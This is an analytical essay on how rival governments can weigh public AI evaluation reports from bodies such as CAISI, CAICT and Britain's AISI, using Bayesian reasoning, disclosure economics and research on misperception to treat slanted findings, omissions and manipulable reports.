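Results deserve more weight when the rival can rerun the tests. If fear of exposure cut false passes from 80% to 5%, a pass would raise the rival's belief to 95% instead of 54%. But rerunning a test checks only the reported score. Bertomeu and Cheynel show that stricter penalties for literal untruths reduce bias but make senders pass on more of the flaws in the official language. Similarly, a state that reports its test scores exactly also passes on any flaws in the tests.

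Comparing language versions and channels helps a rival if different motives shaped them. With the earlier variances of 100, the rival should give one report a weight of one half. The average of two reports with unrelated biases should get two thirds, because the biases partly cancel. If the same ministry wrote both for the same reason, the second adds nothing. A claim that appears only in the version for domestic readers is still useful, because it shows what the state wanted those readers to hear but preferred not to tell others.

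Omissions are the hardest part. Suppose a state publishes 90% of its good results on some danger and 20% of its bad ones, and the rival starts with even odds that the result would be bad. What silence means then depends on the chance that the state ran the test at all:

| Chance that the state ran the test | Chance of a bad result, given silence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 81% |
| 50% | 62% |
| 20% | 54% |

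A gap in a report may mean that the state never ran the test, in which case "a bad result" means the result it would have got. Before inferring much from a gap, an analyst should therefore look for evidence of testing, such as an earlier round on the same subject, a published plan or a job advertisement.

### Three reports read this way

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro found an eight-month lag, which makes American industry look better to buyers and Congress. It also found that V4 Pro was usually cheaper, which makes American industry look worse to the same buyers, so the price finding deserves more trust. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one public benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, to rule out errors in its setup, and this gives anyone rerunning the public benchmarks a useful starting point. The page has no safety findings, although CAISI had published some on earlier DeepSeek models.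 Bad findings would have helped American sellers, so the omission may mean that V4 Pro did better than its predecessors, that CAISI didn't run the tests, or that officials withheld the results for security reasons. It doesn't suggest that CAISI was hiding a DeepSeek failure to protect American prestige.

CAICT's update on hallucination was useful to companies choosing a model, and the high error rates made its industry look worse to them. The missing results on power-seeking would matter more if CAICT were likely to have run those tests that quarter. It seems to rotate its topics, so the gap belongs in the lower half of the table.

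Britain's AISI risked its access to models by reporting unfavourable findings, so all of those findings are somewhat credible. The most credible is its admission that it set up some tests badly, because this hurt its reputation as a careful tester. Outsiders can't rerun the tests on closed models, but they can compare AISI's account with Anthropic's parallel study, whose author has different interests.

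### Why read public reports if you have spies?

A rival that stole the test log would not need to interpret the press release, but intelligence is rarely perfect, and a biased report can still add to it. Suppose the rival's uncertainty about a score has a variance of 100, and an intelligence estimate cuts this to 50. A public report whose bias has a variance of 100 then cuts it further, to about 33, which is a smaller reduction than the report would have produced without the intelligence.

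A rival's spying may also lead a state to report more honestly. Heinle and Verrecchia find that firms bias their reports less when investors have more information from other firms, because investors then rely less on any one report and a firm gains less by slanting its own. A state that expects its rival to have other sources similarly has less to gain from slanting its report.

Whether espionage helps a rival learn more depends on what deters the state from being open. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show that better outside information can leave a reader worse off when publishing harms the sender, just as a second testing institute can make the first publish less. They find no such danger when lying or hiding information harms the sender. In later work on disclosure costs, Kartik and colleagues argue that the same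 reasoning holds even if the reader doesn't know whether the sender wants to look better or worse than it is. Espionage should therefore help against a state tempted to falsify its results, but it might make a state that dislikes publishing publish even less.

Good intelligence also doesn't settle what a country's leaders believe. Yarhi-Milo's selective attention thesis is that political leaders and intelligence services find different signs of an adversary's intentions credible, and that leaders often rely on their own theories and expectations. A president may react to a foreign minister's speech about AI safety while analysts focus on how many chips that minister's country has. Outsiders can't say how often the objection holds, because how much either side's spies can see inside the other's AI laboratories is not public.

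### Readers who see what they expect

The calculations so far assume a reader who wants the truth and knows how to weigh evidence. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) gives reasons to doubt that governments read this way. He argues that decision-makers fit new information into their existing beliefs, especially when the information is ambiguous and they are confident in those beliefs. He cites an experiment in which people took longer to recognise trick playing cards, such as red spades, than normal cards, and sometimes mistook them for normal ones at first.

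Jervis also hypothesised that governments tend to see other states as more hostile, centralised and coordinated than they are. A Chinese official might therefore read a commerce secretary's boast and a technician's table as parts of one plan. He further hypothesised that governments hold on to their beliefs more easily when contradictory evidence arrives bit by bit, since they can explain away each piece. Five independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, should together raise a reader's confidence in a claim from 50% to 88%, but a reader who dismisses each one as minor stays at 50%.

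A rival that still has doubts after reading a favorable report isn't necessarily making a mistake. If it starts out only 10% confident that a state's models are well controlled, a pass with a likelihood ratio of 3.2 should raise its confidence to just 26%, so it can read the report correctly and still disagree with a more trusting reader. Jervis notes that Churchill, who was right about Hitler, fitted each new fact to his existing view much as Chamberlain did.

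Extra caution can also be sensible when one mistake is worse than the other. If wrongly relaxing would harm the rival three times as much as wrongly racing, the rival should relax only when it is more than 75% confident that control is good. A pass that brings its confidence to 76% would therefore change its policy, but 63% would not be enough. In that case, uncertainty about the state's motive determines whether the report calms the rival or has no effect.

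A rival misreads a report when it reinterprets the evidence to protect its conclusion, for instance by deciding only after it sees a pass that prestige must have driven the report. An analyst can catch this by writing down, before the report appears, what the rival should believe after "passed" and after "failed". In the first row of the pass/fail table, these figures are 76% and 7%. Weighted by how often each report appears, they average exactly 50%, the rival's starting estimate. An analyst who would lower the estimate after either result has decided what to think before reading the report. Jervis recommends much the same precaution of stating in advance what would count for and against a theory, and also suggests appointing people to argue the unpopular view.

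Laboratory evidence suggests that such precautions are necessary. *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (2021) reports an experiment on political beliefs in which readers knew the senders' incentives in every round and had practised being senders themselves. Senders with stronger incentives said they relied less on the truth. Readers didn't adjust for this, although they did take the senders' political party into account. A government could easily make the same mistake by distrusting a report because of which country published it while overlooking what that country stood to gain from each claim.

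A state that understands its rival's biases can also exploit them. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) finds that a reader can end up either better or worse off when the sender knows the reader's bias than when the sender assumes the reader is unbiased. But in the paper's model, where the bias is linear, a biased reader does at least as well with the sender's information as with none.

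### Senders who write for the procedure

If a state knows how its rival interprets its reports, it can write them to get a favorable response. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study this problem for search engines and lenders, whose users learn to game their rules. They recommend committing in advance to rely on the data less than seems justified, because people then have less reason to manipulate it.

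In the example with one audience, the weight the rival gave the report settled at 0.68. If the rival publicly committed to 0.59, the state would slant its report less, and the rival's average squared error would fall by about 9%. The commitment would be hard to keep, because the less slanted report would justify a weight of about 0.74. An analyst would want to rely on it more, and once the state expected that, it would go back to slanting. A standing rule, such as never acting on a single public report, may be easier to keep than a promise to ignore good evidence.

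Some parts of the procedure are harder to game than others. To get credit for results its rival can rerun, a state has to publish results that hold up when rerun, which is what the rival wants. A state can make all its language versions identical, but then it can't tell each audience what that audience would like to hear. Small admissions are easier to fake, so the analyst should judge admissions by how much they harm the state that makes them, not by how humble they sound.

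Omissions leave the most room for manipulation. If a state keeps secret which tests it runs, a rival can't conclude much from a missing result, because the test may never have taken place. Publishing a list of planned tests before anyone knows the results would address this. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks for V4 Pro in advance, but because that commitment was internal, Beijing can't see whether any results are missing. If the list were public, a rival could ask about each missing result, and a state that withheld one would at least have to explain why.
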